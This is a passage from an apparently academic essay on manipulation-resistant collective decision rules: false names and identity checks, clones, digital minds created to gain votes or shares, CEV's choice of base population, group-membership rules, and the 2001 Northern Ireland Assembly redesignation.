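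The rule uses chance only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2c), a threshold that doesn't depend on the number of voters. If each voter's preference is an independent random draw, such close results become rare as the electorate grows, and the probability that the majority's choice wins approaches 1.

However, this works only if people can't share the cost. With c at 0.15 and two real votes on each side, two allies who each cast an extra vote raise their favourite's chance from 50% to 80%, so each gains 0.30 for a cost of 0.15. If k allies split the cost of one extra vote, each pays c/k, so a rule that resists them can raise the probability by no more than c/k at that step. The table applies both versions of the rule to a vote of 99 to 1.

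| Cost of an extra vote (value of winning = 1) | Majority's chance if people pay alone | Majority's chance if allies share costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 59.8% | 50.5% |
| 0.005 | 99% | 52.6% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 55.2% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |

Under the second version, larger electorates no longer solve the problem. Wagman and Conitzer show that if c is 0.1 and each voter's chance of preferring a given option is between one-third and two-thirds, the majority's choice loses at least 40% of the time in very large electorates.

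The designer must also know a minimum for c that applies to every voter, and c depends on the stakes. If a false name takes ten cents' worth of effort and winning is worth $10 to a voter, c is 0.01 and a lead of 50 votes guarantees a win. If winning is worth $1,000, c is 0.0001 and the lead must be 5,000 votes. The amount of effort that protects a poll about a park may therefore give almost no protection when people are dividing influence over the whole future.

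Costs give less protection to a veto with a sharp threshold. If exactly 10 of 100 voters object under the 10% rule, one false supporter can pass the proposal. A supporter would pay for that vote unless it cost as much as the result was worth to them. A cost also doesn't protect minorities by itself. As the cost rises, Wagman and Conitzer's rule approaches ordinary majority rule, and the lone dissenter loses the influence they have under the free-vote theorem.

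### Checking some of the identities

Verifying every voter's identity solves the problem of false names, but it is expensive and ends anonymity. Conitzer (2007), in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, asked how many checks are enough.

The organiser collects the votes, then asks some of the voters to identify themselves. Someone who used several names can answer for only one of them, because using the same identity twice would expose the fraud. The organiser deletes every vote whose owner doesn't answer and starts again with the remaining votes.

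Conitzer and Yokoo give the exact condition for this to work. A set of votes is suspect if one person could have cast them all and would have done better that way than by voting once. The organiser must check at least two votes in every suspect set, so that anyone who cast the whole set fails at least one check.

Suppose A beats B by 60 votes to 40 under majority rule. To have changed the result by fraud, one person would need to control at least 21 of A's votes. Checking 41 of A's voters leaves 19 unchecked, so any set of 21 includes at least two who were checked. Nobody needs to check B's voters, because B lost.

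Applying the same condition to the 10% veto gives the following numbers for 100 votes.

| Objections among 100 votes | Result | Votes to check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Passes | 28 of 97 supporters |
| 9 | Passes | 82 of 91 supporters |
| 10 | Blocked | All 10 objectors |
| 20 | Blocked | 9 of 20 objectors |

When the vote is close to the threshold, the organiser has to check nearly everyone on the winning side. If a veto succeeds narrowly, this means asking members of a small minority to reveal who they are, which may be dangerous if the majority is hostile. The procedure also doesn't stop someone from borrowing a willing friend's identity, which Conitzer and Yokoo class as collusion, or from stealing one.

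Organisers can also use social networks to detect fake accounts. A cheat can easily link fake accounts to one another but struggles to get strangers to accept them as friends, so the fakes are often connected to everyone else only through the cheat's real account. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a procedure that starts from accounts the organiser trusts and excludes any account that would lose all connection to them if a small number of other accounts were removed. That number depends on how many people might conspire. The organiser then repeats the process with the remaining accounts, because fakes could otherwise help other accounts to stay in.

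They accept that this will exclude some real people with few connections. Such exclusions are particularly serious for minority protection, because a small religious community with little outside contact can look just like a cluster of fake accounts.

An organiser who can't prevent all false names may still be able to judge how far to trust the result. In *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections*, Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer (2012) model each voter as having a random number of identities. The organiser can influence the distribution of these numbers, for instance by making registration harder. They provide a criterion for comparing such measures and a statistical test of the outcome. If 60 people support A, 40 support B and everyone has two identities on average, we would expect a vote of about 120 to 80, which still favours A, the side with more supporters. They assume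 that voters acquire identities independently, which would not hold if a well-organised group registered false names together.

### Copies of people and copies of options

Identity checks work because a false name has no separate person behind it. A real copy of a mind could answer for itself and would pass every check. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) has a similar weakness, because an AI that reads minds would find a second mind in a copy. False names should achieve nothing under CEV, since the AI would find no second mind behind them.

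The theorems concern only ballots, so they apply equally to copies and false names. If a rule satisfies the weak form and participation, a thousand copies who all want the same thing have no more effect than one. This is the right result for false names, but for copies it may mean ignoring 999 persons with claims of their own. The rule would do the same to a thousand ordinary people who happened to agree.

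The motives for making copies and false names also differ. If a member of C in the running example invents another member, they can keep the additional 1.5 units. If they make a copy that joins C, the copy receives those units and may want to keep them. The original gains only if they care about a cause that the copy will also support, and the copy may later change its mind.

Besides copying voters, people can copy options. In 1987, the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a separate requirement for this, called independence of clones. Options are clones if every voter ranks them with no other option in between. A rule is independent of clones if adding a clone neither helps nor harms the options outside its group, and doesn't change whether some member of the group wins.

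The Borda count fails this test. It gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Suppose 60 people prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so A wins by 60 points to 40. The 40 then nominate B2, a slightly worse version of B that everyone ranks just below it. Everyone still votes once and ranks the options honestly, but A now has 120 points, B has 140 and B2 has 40, so B wins.

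A rule can resist one kind of copying but not the other. Under majority rule, screening out duplicate options doesn't stop people from voting twice. Conitzer's lottery resists double voting but is vulnerable to duplicate options, because it draws its pair from the list of options. If 99 people prefer A to B and one prefers B to A, each option has a 50% chance. If the dissenter adds eight clones of B, A's chance falls to 10%. The 99 can respond by adding clones of A, and each side's chance of winning then equals its share of the options on the list.

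## Creating new persons to gain shares

Deleting a false name wrongs nobody, but a new person may have a real claim even if someone created them only to gain influence, because they had no part in that plan.

Parents can add people to their side by having children, but this is slow, and the children may disagree with them. Even if every couple has four children, a population roughly doubles each generation, so it takes about 250 years to grow a thousandfold.

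Digital minds, which would run on computers, could multiply much faster. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that anyone with enough hardware can copy software exactly, and that the minds' own work could pay for more hardware. If their number doubled every day, it would grow a thousandfold in ten days. Each copy would start with the skills and opinions of a mature mind. *Ideas wanted*, a forum post about human minds copied into software, asked whether democracy could survive when one person can become many.

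In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) doubt that any current AI system is a person, but think it may soon be possible to design one that is. They use the philosopher John Rawls's standard, which requires a capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, meaning a view of what is worth pursuing in life. They argue that a machine could meet this standard without feeling anything. If so, digital minds could have political claims even if nobody can settle whether they are conscious.

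### A founder and 900 new minds

Suppose 100 people share 100 units equally, and one of them, the founder, creates 900 new minds. The founder and these new minds, together called the founder's line, now make up 901 of the population's 1,000 members. The table compares equal shares for everyone with inherited shares, where the line divides the founder's original unit among its members.

| | Founder's line | Each member of the line | Each of the other 99 people |
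|---|---|---|---|
| Before creation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal shares | 90.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Inherited shares | 1 | 0.0011 | 1 |

The line receives 90.1% of the total under equal shares. Under inherited shares it stays at 1%, so each member receives about 0.001% of the total.

The founder's personal share shrinks under both rules, from 1 unit to 0.1 under equal shares. As with copies, the strategy works if the new minds support the founder's cause. It also works if the units are votes, because a line with a majority can vote to take everything else. The founder needs only 99 creations for this, which give the line 100 of the 199 votes.

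Some minds might not even need a shared cause to gain shares this way. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that artificial persons could split into any number of duplicates and merge back into one. A founder who split just before an equal division and merged just after it would personally end up with 90.1 units.

### Equal shares for everyone who exists

The best argument for equal shares is that people don't choose how they come into existence. Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle that two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever their origin. If one of the 900 has the same needs and abilities as one of the 99, it is hard to justify giving them different shares.

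The 99 don't have to become poorer. If the new minds' work raises the total from 100 units to 10,000, everyone gets 10 units. But growth can't make up for a loss of political control, since the 99 would still have only 9.9% of the votes. Shulman and Bostrom warn that a digital majority could control transfer payments and the system of property rights.

Growth may also fail to keep up with copying. Shulman and Bostrom describe how people could keep producing digital minds until wages barely covered the cost of running one. Such wages might be too low for a human to live on, and a universal basic income would then have to fall towards the same level. Giving the money to whoever benefits most would be even worse for humans, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

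*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two problems: a single being might gain more from resources than any human could, and many beings with ordinary claims might together outweigh humanity. The founder's example involves only the second problem, so a limit on how much any one being can claim would not protect the 99.

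Equal shares also give everyone a reason to copy themselves. If all 100 people create 900 minds each, there are 90,100 persons, and each line is back to 1 unit, or about 0.0011 per member. Inherited shares would produce the same division, but under equal shares anyone who can't or won't make copies also ends up with only about 0.0011 units.

### Inherited shares

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if humans could duplicate themselves, they might have to share their votes with their copies. Otherwise, elections would depend on who could afford the most copies.

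This removes the incentive to create voters without requiring anyone to investigate motives. The line has 1 unit whether the founder creates 900 minds or none, and splitting before a division and merging afterwards does not increase its share. The rule treats creation as splitting an existing claim, which already gains nothing under a proportional rule. It also works whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running in two places, a question Shulman and Bostrom leave open.

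The main objection is that created persons are disadvantaged by someone else's choice. A member of the line has a share about 900 times smaller than that of one of the 99, purely because of their ancestry. If the rule applied to human families, an only child would inherit a couple's full 2 units, while six siblings would get a third of a unit each. Many societies accept such differences in inherited money but would not accept them in votes.

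In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively argue that equal moral status doesn't require equal treatment in every respect. For example, the ease of copying digital minds may justify special rules for their reproduction. Their argument supports some difference in treatment, but a 900-fold difference needs a stronger defence.

How the line divides its share also matters. *New in Draft*, a blog post on moral puzzles about unhumanlike AI, imagines Shriya-1, who loves science but hates housework, so she makes a duplicate to do the housework. The post suggests that half of Shriya-1's money should probably go to the duplicate, who would otherwise be trapped in a miserable life. Requiring an equal split would protect duplicates and make creating them for selfish reasons expensive.

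The rule must also establish who created whom. If a mind of unknown parentage receives a new unit of its own, the founder can hide the origin of all 900 minds, giving the line 901 of the 1,000 units. If such minds receive nothing, a mind abandoned by an untraceable creator is left destitute.

### Limits on creation and a duty to endow

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. Societies would probably introduce permits and quotas, or make prospective parents post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. They argue that if such rules would be acceptable for humans with this ability, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds.

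A duty to endow new minds protects them as well as everyone else. Under inherited shares, the founder may create minds who don't have enough to live on. If each member of the line, including the founder, must have 0.1 units, a founder with one unit can create at most nine minds.

The protection from an endowment requirement depends on how much each new person needs to live on. If a digital mind needs only 0.001 units, the founder can endow 900 of them with 0.9 units. The other people keep their resources, but if each new mind can vote, the founder gains control of the electorate for less than one person's share. An endowment requirement therefore needs a separate rule for votes. Equal quotas for creating new persons would also limit how many votes the rich could create, as long as nobody could sell their permits.

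The main objection to limits on creating new persons is that they restrict reproductive freedom and require intrusive enforcement. Because someone could secretly create minds on a private computer, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society would need the power to monitor any hardware capable of running them. They suggest using digital inspectors that report crimes and then delete their other memories of the search. This would reduce the loss of privacy, but people would still have to trust whoever controlled the inspectors.

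Even a strict limit on creating minds needs a backup rule for minds that someone creates illegally. Giving these minds full votes would let the offender succeed, while denying them votes would punish them for an offence they did not commit. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies from illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds with a different origin.

### Moral standing without votes

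Another response is to protect new minds from harm without giving them votes. A ban on torturing the 99 protects them just as well if it also covers 900 others, whereas each additional vote dilutes everyone else's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for giving digital people negative rights, which require others not to interfere with them, such as the rights to own property, make contracts, and perhaps sue humans who harm them. But it warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Even without votes, digital people who can own property could buy up most of the economy.

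Public opinion may favour this kind of compromise. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, the median respondent expected 50% of citizens to support basic protection from harm for digital minds, but only 30% to support wider civil rights. Only 50 people answered each question.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) objects to denying digital minds a say. Its example is Emma, a hypothetical digital mind closely modelled on a human brain, which a company trains and sells. Emma is subject to laws and economic arrangements that she can't influence. The paper argues that this plausibly wrongs her, because rational agents with her capacities have a significant interest in taking part in decisions about those laws and arrangements.

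Minds without votes also can't stop the original 100 people from repealing their protections whenever those become inconvenient. A personal veto of the kind Cederborg proposed would help by letting each of the 900 block decisions about their own treatment, without letting them outvote the 99 on everything else. They would still have no say on shared matters, such as taxes or the supply of computing power.

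*New in Draft* describes a rich AI person who makes a million duplicates just in time for an election, and suggests a waiting period before the duplicates can vote. This prevents anyone from adding voters at the last minute, but a creator who is willing to wait still gets the majority.

### Whether a creator can bind the created

The argument for binding new persons to their creator's choice is strongest when they are exact copies. If the founder agrees to share one unit and then makes copies, each copy remembers agreeing. Bostrom and Shulman point out that we hold people responsible for what they did when they were younger, and that copies may be more closely related to one another than a person is to their distant past self. They infer that related copies may share rights and responsibilities.

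The comparison also suggests that people should not be able to bind their copies to terms to which they can't bind their own future selves. Bankruptcy law, for example, releases people from debts they can't repay, and most legal systems forbid people from selling themselves into slavery.

A child or a newly designed mind has no memory of agreeing to its share. A creator could design a mind to approve of a small share, but *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* raises doubts about such engineered consent. Nobody can consent in advance to the process that produces their consent. Consent given during training may also rest on deception, and it may not last as the mind changes.

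Shulman and Bostrom are more sympathetic to designing minds that support human rights and privileges. Unlike human parents, programmers may have no natural default to leave in place, so they have to choose some preferences. Programmers might also be able to avoid creating inner conflict in the minds they design. Even if this makes the design permissible, a mind's approval of its share can't show that the share is fair, because a creator could equally design a mind to approve of receiving nothing.

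The founder might instead argue that the new minds have no complaint, because otherwise they would never have existed. Emma's makers could likewise claim that her life is good on balance. The paper replies that benefits don't usually cancel wrongs. Stealing $1,000 from a colleague is wrong even if you once helped her get a large pay rise.

If this reply is right, the 900 may have a complaint against the founder, who created them with too little to live on. Their claim to equal shares from the 99, who had no part in the decision, is less clear. But if the founder can't support them, they may be entitled to help from people who did nothing to cause their need.

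### What a guaranteed minimum does to the incentive

A guaranteed minimum would provide that help, but it can again let people gain by creating new persons. Suppose shares are inherited, but everyone is guaranteed a minimum, and the other 99 people make up any shortfall in the founder's line.

| Minimum per person | Units going to the founder's line | Units left for each of the 99 |
|---|---|---|
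| 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 9.01 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 45.05 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 90.1 | 0.1 |

A minimum of 0.001 units changes nothing, because each member of the line already has slightly more than that. A higher minimum moves units from the 99 to the line, and a minimum of 0.1 produces the same result as equal shares.

The less the minds need to live, the more useful this is to the founder. If the minimum is 0.01 units and they need all of it, they have nothing to spare for the founder's cause. If they need only 0.002 each, the line has about 7.2 units to spare, compared with the single unit the founder started with. A cash minimum set high enough for humans would leave digital minds with a large surplus if they were cheaper to run.

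Providing computing time instead of cash would remove most of this surplus. It would not deter a founder who wanted more minds to exist, because other people would still pay for the minds' upkeep. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal safety net would require limits on reproduction in the short run as well as the very long run. Requiring creators to fund the minimum in advance would also reduce the incentive. The public would then pay only when a creator evaded the requirement or the money ran out.

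Even a tiny guaranteed minimum can become impossible to provide if the number of recipients keeps growing. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that every human might receive at least one quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources. If every created mind had the same guarantee, a quadrillion of them would use up everything.

### Why CEV starts with people now living

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would give all living humans equal weight. On Arbital, he argues against including other mammals from the start because this might be an irreversible mistake. If including them is right, humans' extrapolated volitions could add them, since people who knew more and had thought longer would want to. He also worries that extrapolated animals might have preferences we would find appalling, such as wanting to rule over other, suffering animals.

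He recognises that both arguments could also justify including only the people who build the AI. He would include all of humanity because "everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for people to settle on it without negotiation. Living people, unlike animals and the dead, can object if the project leaves them out. People who care about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them.

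However, Yudkowsky also includes young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, who can't object either. He replies that ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead, and that these people will live in the future the AI creates. Animals and digital minds may live in that future too, so his second reason also favours including them.

If the base includes only humans who are alive when the AI fixes it, nobody can gain weight by creating minds afterward. People could still have more children beforehand, and the rule would have to specify whether a copied human mind counts as a living human.

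The people who decide whether to admit others later are the ones who would lose influence by admitting them. If they exclude digital minds because they misunderstand them, extrapolation should correct the mistake. Extrapolation is less likely to change the minds of the majority of would-be slave owners that Arbital describes, because they may already understand the situation.

### Rival ways to assign weight

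A commenter on Arbital doubts that any choice is a strong Schelling point, and imagines five people who each make a different proposal. Each proposal could be manipulated in a different way.

| Proposal | How people could gain influence |
|---|---|
| Alice: equal weight for each living person | Having children before the AI starts |
| Bob: equal weight for every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate | Creating large numbers of simple minds |
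| Carol, who is rich: weight according to current influence | Acquiring more money and power |
| Dennis: equal weight for every human who has ever lived | Having children, although the dead would dilute the effect |
| Evelyn, who has many children: weight for people who would have existed in future generations | Making it likely that they would have many descendants |

Evelyn's proposal would be especially easy to exploit, because the founder would only need to convince the AI that 900 minds would have existed, without creating them.

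The commenter also questions whether equal weights would prevent conflict, since they would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who might then resist the project. If the aim is cooperation, it may seem more natural to give everyone enough influence that they have no reason to resist. The founder would then gain nothing by creating powerless minds, but anyone who became better able to obstruct the project would gain influence. Shulman and Bostrom likewise warn that weights based on bargaining power come close to "might makes right".

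Greater wealth could make the choice of weights less important. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds that benefit from them more efficiently, and 0.01% to humans. They suggest that humans might find this at least 90% as good as having everything, because total resources would be so large. The commenter accepts that growth could resolve conflicts between people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and 0.01% of resources would give them little influence over that.

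### Including animals and digital minds from the start

Supporters of a wider base compare a human-only base to an AI that extrapolates only men's wishes, or only those of the chief executive whose company built it. These people might turn out to care about everyone else, but few outsiders would want to depend on that. Animals and digital minds would be in the same position under a human-only base, and humanity's treatment of farm animals suggests that they would have even more reason to worry.

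The potential harm is also greater, because a civilisation that ignored digital minds could create enormous numbers of suffering ones. On this view, the AI should include any being with a real chance of being able to suffer. Trying to include them could still backfire by provoking opposition from people who want a human-only base.

A further difficulty is that if the AI tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create vast numbers of minds that were easy to please. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. The AI could avoid this by consulting only the minds that exist when it makes each decision, and adding new ones as they appear. Supporters of this approach argue that the existing minds would foresee the consequences and refuse to create minds that would take control for worthless ends.

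Foreseeing the result deters only the people who would dislike it. Suppose the AI follows a simple majority of 100 people, and 51 of them want to make their control permanent. They can have the AI create 900 minds that agree with them, giving their side 951 of the 1,000 votes.

Inherited shares would keep this group at 51%, but would also weaken the protection that a wider base is meant to provide. If the majority created 900 minds to exploit, those minds could outvote their creators under equal shares, but would have too little weight to stop the abuse under inherited shares.

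## Deciding who belongs to a protected minority

The rule in the running example protects any group that is small enough. Most real protections instead apply to a named minority, such as an ethnic or religious community. This removes the reward for splitting, but someone then has to decide who belongs.

Three tests are common. Under self-declaration, people belong if they say they do. Under recognition, they belong if enough others agree. The third test relies on records or on traits that people can't easily change, such as ancestry or appearance.

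| Test | Who can cheat | Who is wrongly excluded | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Anyone willing to make a false claim | Members who are afraid to declare themselves | Each person |
| Recognition | People who vouch for one another, or who have a friend inside | Members who are isolated or unpopular | Whoever gives the endorsements |
| Records or fixed traits | People who forge records, or who have the trait but don't share the minority's situation | Converts, borderline cases and people whose records are lost | Whoever keeps the records or judges the trait |

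### The case for self-declaration

Kasher and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*, treated membership in a group as a problem of combining opinions. Everyone lists the people they consider to be Js, where J can be any group, possibly including themselves, and a rule combines these lists into an official one. Membership has to be decided, for example, when Sikhs are to be the legal guardians of certain temples or when Israel's Law of Return gives Jews a right to citizenship.

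They proposed five conditions:

- Consensus: a person whom everyone considers a J is one, and a person whom nobody considers a J is not.
- Symmetry: two people in exactly the same position, both in the opinions they hold and in the opinions others hold about them, get the same answer.
- Monotonicity: gaining a supporter never costs anyone their membership, and losing one never earns it.
- Independence: whether someone is a J depends only on opinions about that person and on which other people are Js.
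- The liberal principle: if anyone considers themselves a J, the official list is not empty. If anyone considers themselves a non-J, it does not include everyone.

Self-declaration is the only rule that meets all five. To see why, suppose Ann considers herself a J but some other rule leaves her out.

1. Take away any support Ann has from other people. By monotonicity, she is still out. Call the people who are now on the official list the insiders.
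2. Change the lists so that Ann and each insider name only themselves, and everyone else names nobody. By consensus, nobody else is a J.
3. Ann and the insiders are now in identical positions, so by symmetry either all of them are Js or none are. The liberal principle rules out an empty list, so Ann is a J.
4. But Ann still has only her own support, as in step 1, and the other Js are the same people as before. By independence, her status can't have changed, which is a contradiction.

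A similar argument applies to people who deny being Js. *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who is a J?"* later showed that three of the five conditions are enough.

The liberal principle is the most disputable condition. Without it, a rule could admit only people whom everyone recognises and still meet the other four. Kasher and Rubinstein thought fairness might require some self-determination in political groups but not in professional ones. They called their analysis "a purely logical exercise".

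None of the conditions depends on whether a declaration is true. Self-declaration therefore admits everyone who claims membership, including impostors. Craven (2023) notes that even when there is no reward for lying, critics of censuses based only on self-designation deny that the results show who is "really" in a category.

Kasher and Rubinstein also prove a result about groups that, like minorities, can't include everyone. They assume that every opinion, and the official list, must put at least one person inside the group and at least one outside. If the rule respects consensus and judges each person only by opinions about that person, the same individual must decide every case. Saporiti (2011), in *A Proof for 'Who is a J' Impossibility Theorem*, gives a direct proof.

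Majority voting can make everyone a member even when each voter leaves somebody out. Suppose person 1 names 1 and 2 as members, person 2 names 1 and 3, and person 3 names 2 and 3. Each person gets two of the three votes, so all three become members. A rule that decides on each applicant separately can't take into account whether everyone else has been admitted.

### Endorsement quotas

Samet and Schmeidler (1998), in *Between Liberalism and Democracy*, studied rules between self-declaration and a majority vote. A person's view of their own membership stands if at least s people share it, counting the person concerned. Otherwise, the opposite view prevails. The rule is self-declaration when s is 1, and amounts to a majority vote when s is about half the population, the largest value they allow.

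The rules now known as consent rules, published in 2003, set two quotas. Someone who says they belong needs s people, counting themselves, to say so, and someone who says they don't belong needs t people to agree, again counting themselves. *Fine-Grained View on Bribery for Group Identification* (2021) gives the condition that s + t can't exceed n + 2, where n is the number of people. Suppose the condition is broken because n is 100 and both quotas are 60. Bea says she isn't a member, and 58 others agree. That is one person short of the quota, so the rule makes her a member against her will. If she then changes her mind and claims membership, she has only 42 supporters, counting herself, so the rule excludes her. *How Hard Is It to Control A Group?* (2016) explains that the condition prevents this by ensuring that an extra supporter never makes anyone lose their membership.

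Requiring endorsements stops a lone impostor, but a group can get around the rule by endorsing one another. Suppose that joining C in the running example takes five endorsements, including one's own. If five members of A agree to endorse themselves and each other, each has five endorsements and qualifies, even if the other 95 people object. C grows from 12 members to 17 and receives 25.5 units. The impostors get 7.5 units between them, up from about 3.9, while the 65 people left in A drop from 0.79 units each to 0.73.

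A quota of six would stop these five, but not a group of six. C has only 12 members, so if outsiders won't endorse them, any quota above 12 excludes the whole group. Twelve impostors can meet any quota that C can meet alone, because they can produce the same pattern of endorsements and the rule only counts endorsements. Higher quotas also exclude more real members. With a quota of five, a member of C whom only three others know has four endorsements, counting their own, and fails.

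Samet and Schmeidler show that if voters' preferences are separable, honest voting is the best strategy under these rules, whatever others do. "Honest" here means naming the people one wants in the group, so an impostor who wants to be in C votes honestly by naming themselves. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent this, because the impostor misreports a fact and not a preference.

The organiser can also influence the result by choosing whose opinions to count. According to *Manipulative Attacks and Group Identification* (2022), adding people can't make anyone a member when s is 1, because nobody else's support matters. With higher quotas, newcomers can supply the missing endorsements. If both quotas are at least two, it is computationally hard to determine whether some set of newcomers would produce exactly the desired list, although the five impostors don't need to determine this.

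### Letting the group choose its members

A natural remedy is to count only endorsements from people who already belong. An earlier method of Kasher's starts with everyone whom the whole society recognises, then adds anyone whom at least one member recognises, and repeats the second step until nobody is left to add. Five impostors with no connection to the group would stay out. But a single careless or bribed member can let in one of them, who can then let in the rest. If nobody has unanimous recognition, the group has no members at all. *Broadening the Complexity-theoretic Analysis of Manipulative Attacks in Group Identification* (2022) describes a variant that starts with everyone who declares themselves a member. This variant keeps out no more impostors than self-declaration does.

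Existing members also have a reason to reject even genuine applicants if they divide a fixed share among themselves. If each newcomer brings extra weight, they can admit friends without giving up any of their own.

Samet and Schmeidler considered a group's right to define itself, meaning that outsiders' opinions don't affect who its members are. They also required monotonicity, a strict form of independence, and equal treatment of claims to belong and claims not to belong. Only self-declaration satisfies all of these conditions. Any other rule that meets the remaining conditions sometimes lets an outsider's opinion decide whether someone belongs. Kasher's method gives up independence, since a person's membership can depend on what people think of whoever vouched for them, but it still gives outsiders a say. If only one person is unanimously recognized as a member, a single outsider can leave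 the group with no members by withdrawing that recognition.

### Redesignation in Northern Ireland

Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly designate themselves as unionist, nationalist or other, and important decisions need support from both unionists and nationalists. The Assembly had safeguards against misuse of this self-declaration from the start. In 2001, members who changed designation had to give 30 days' notice and keep the new designation for the life of the Assembly.

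On 2 November 2001, David Trimble of the Ulster Unionist Party and Mark Durkan of the nationalist SDLP stood together for First Minister and Deputy First Minister. They needed majorities of both the unionist and the nationalist votes, but many unionists opposed sharing power with Sinn Féin because of its links to the IRA. Before the vote, the Assembly relaxed its rules so that two members of the Women's Coalition, a cross-community party, could immediately redesignate, one as a unionist and one as a nationalist. Trimble and Durkan still fell one unionist vote short, according to the official record of the Northern Ireland Assembly (2001).

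Four days later, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's record for 6 November, the Assembly changed its rules to let members redesignate immediately and change again on seven days' notice. It then repeated the election.

| | Election, 2 November | Rule change, 6 November | Election, 6 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members, for and against | 72–30 | 70–29 | 70–29 |
| Nationalists in favour | 38 of 38 | 38 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
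| Unionists in favour | 29 of 59 (49.2%) | 28 of 57 (49.1%) | 31 of 60 (51.7%) |
| Result | Failed | Passed | Passed |

After the rule change, the Speaker opened letters from David Ford, Eileen Bell and Seán Neeson changing their designation to unionist. All three belonged to the Alliance Party, which is neither unionist nor nationalist. Their votes raised unionist support from 28 of 57 to 31 of 60, although two of them would have been enough for a majority.

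The rule change passed with slightly less unionist support than the failed election had received, because it needed only 60% of all votes and 40% of each community's. Supporters of the election lacked the unionist votes to win it, but had enough to change who counted as a unionist. Others can therefore get around a group's veto if changing who belongs to the group takes less support than overcoming the veto.

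Peter Robinson of the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) had proposed that a majority of a designation's existing members should have to approve any newcomer. The Assembly rejected this by 70 votes to 29. His proposal would have kept the Alliance members out, because 29 of the 57 unionists who voted that day opposed the election. It would also have let those who benefited from the veto decide who could share it.

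The DUP challenged the election in court, but the House of Lords upheld it by three votes to two, as 4NI's *Reid hits out at election challenge* (2002) reported. The issue in *Robinson v Secretary of State for Northern Ireland* (2002) was whether an election held after a six-week deadline was valid, so the judges did not have to decide whether the Alliance members were really unionists.

Later legislation allows members to change designation only when they join, leave or change a political party. This ties designation to party membership, which is hard to change. Under this rule, the three Alliance members would have had to leave their party to vote as unionists.

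### Whether redesignation was manipulation

Robinson argued that the only valid reason to redesignate was a genuine wish to become a unionist or a nationalist. The Women's Coalition had said publicly that its "sole aim" was to save the Belfast Agreement, the 1998 peace settlement that created the Northern Ireland Assembly. Peter Weir, an Ulster Unionist who opposed his party leader, said in the Assembly debate of 2 November that 28 unionists could likewise redesignate as nationalists for a single vote. With the Assembly's 42 nationalists, that would have made 70, and the 28 would have supplied exactly the 40% of nationalist support that some decisions required. The Irish Times' *Alliance goes for 'short-term fix' as scorn heaped on redesignation* pointed out that the principle of consent from both communities was meant to apply above all to this election, and that the SDLP had reportedly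 insisted on it.

Jane Morrice of the Women's Coalition replied that her party drew its members and voters from all three designations. When its members first signed the Assembly's roll, they had written "Unionist/Nationalist/Other", which the Assembly did not accept. The SDLP's Alban Maginness argued that the real safeguard was the requirement that rule changes have cross-community support, which this change had.

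The Alliance members could not say that they had been partly unionist all along. On 2 November, Ford had refused to "dress up for Hallowe'en". In *Tough Decisions Leave Alliance with a Role*, the Alliance Party admitted that the situation "stank" but defended redesignating for a week to save the institutions. It objected that designations entrench sectarian division, give some members' votes less effect than others' and discourage people from voting for cross-community parties. They also let a few members block what most of society wants. The party's leader later said in *Leaders Speech* that its members had been forced to "pretend to be something that we are not".

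For the purpose of designing a rule, this was manipulation. The requirement was meant to establish whether unionists consented, and the votes of three people who said they weren't unionists provided no evidence of that. Alliance's objections to the requirement are serious and may justify what the three members did, but they don't make the declarations true. Morrice's case is less clear because her party did represent some unionists, although its decision to send one member to each side was plainly tactical.

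A useful test is whether someone would keep the new identity once it stopped benefiting them. The original rule approximated this by making a change last for the life of the Assembly, whereas Alliance planned to change back after a week. But the timing of a declaration proves little by itself, because people may have long considered themselves members of a minority and had no reason to say so until a new protection gave them one.

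### A veto that large parties can use

The Assembly's other well-known protection, the petition of concern, lets 30 members require cross-community support for a decision instead of a simple majority. The problem is that they don't have to belong to a minority or show that the proposal threatens one.

After the 2011 election, the DUP was the largest party, with 38 of the 108 seats, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Additional info on petitions of concern*. This meant it could meet the threshold alone. The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* counted 115 petitions against 31 bills and motions between 2011 and 2016. DUP members signed 86 of the petitions. The targets included same-sex marriage and welfare reform. On three occasions, a petition concerned a politician who faced a reprimand, which has little to do with protecting a community.

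Professor Tonge, an academic witness, told MPs that the petition "clearly was used as a veto" in these years, often by the DUP alone and most often against welfare legislation (Parallel Parliament, *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting) Debate*, 2021). Nobody had to fake an identity, because the DUP's members were unionists and the trigger depended on their numbers, not on whether unionists needed protection.

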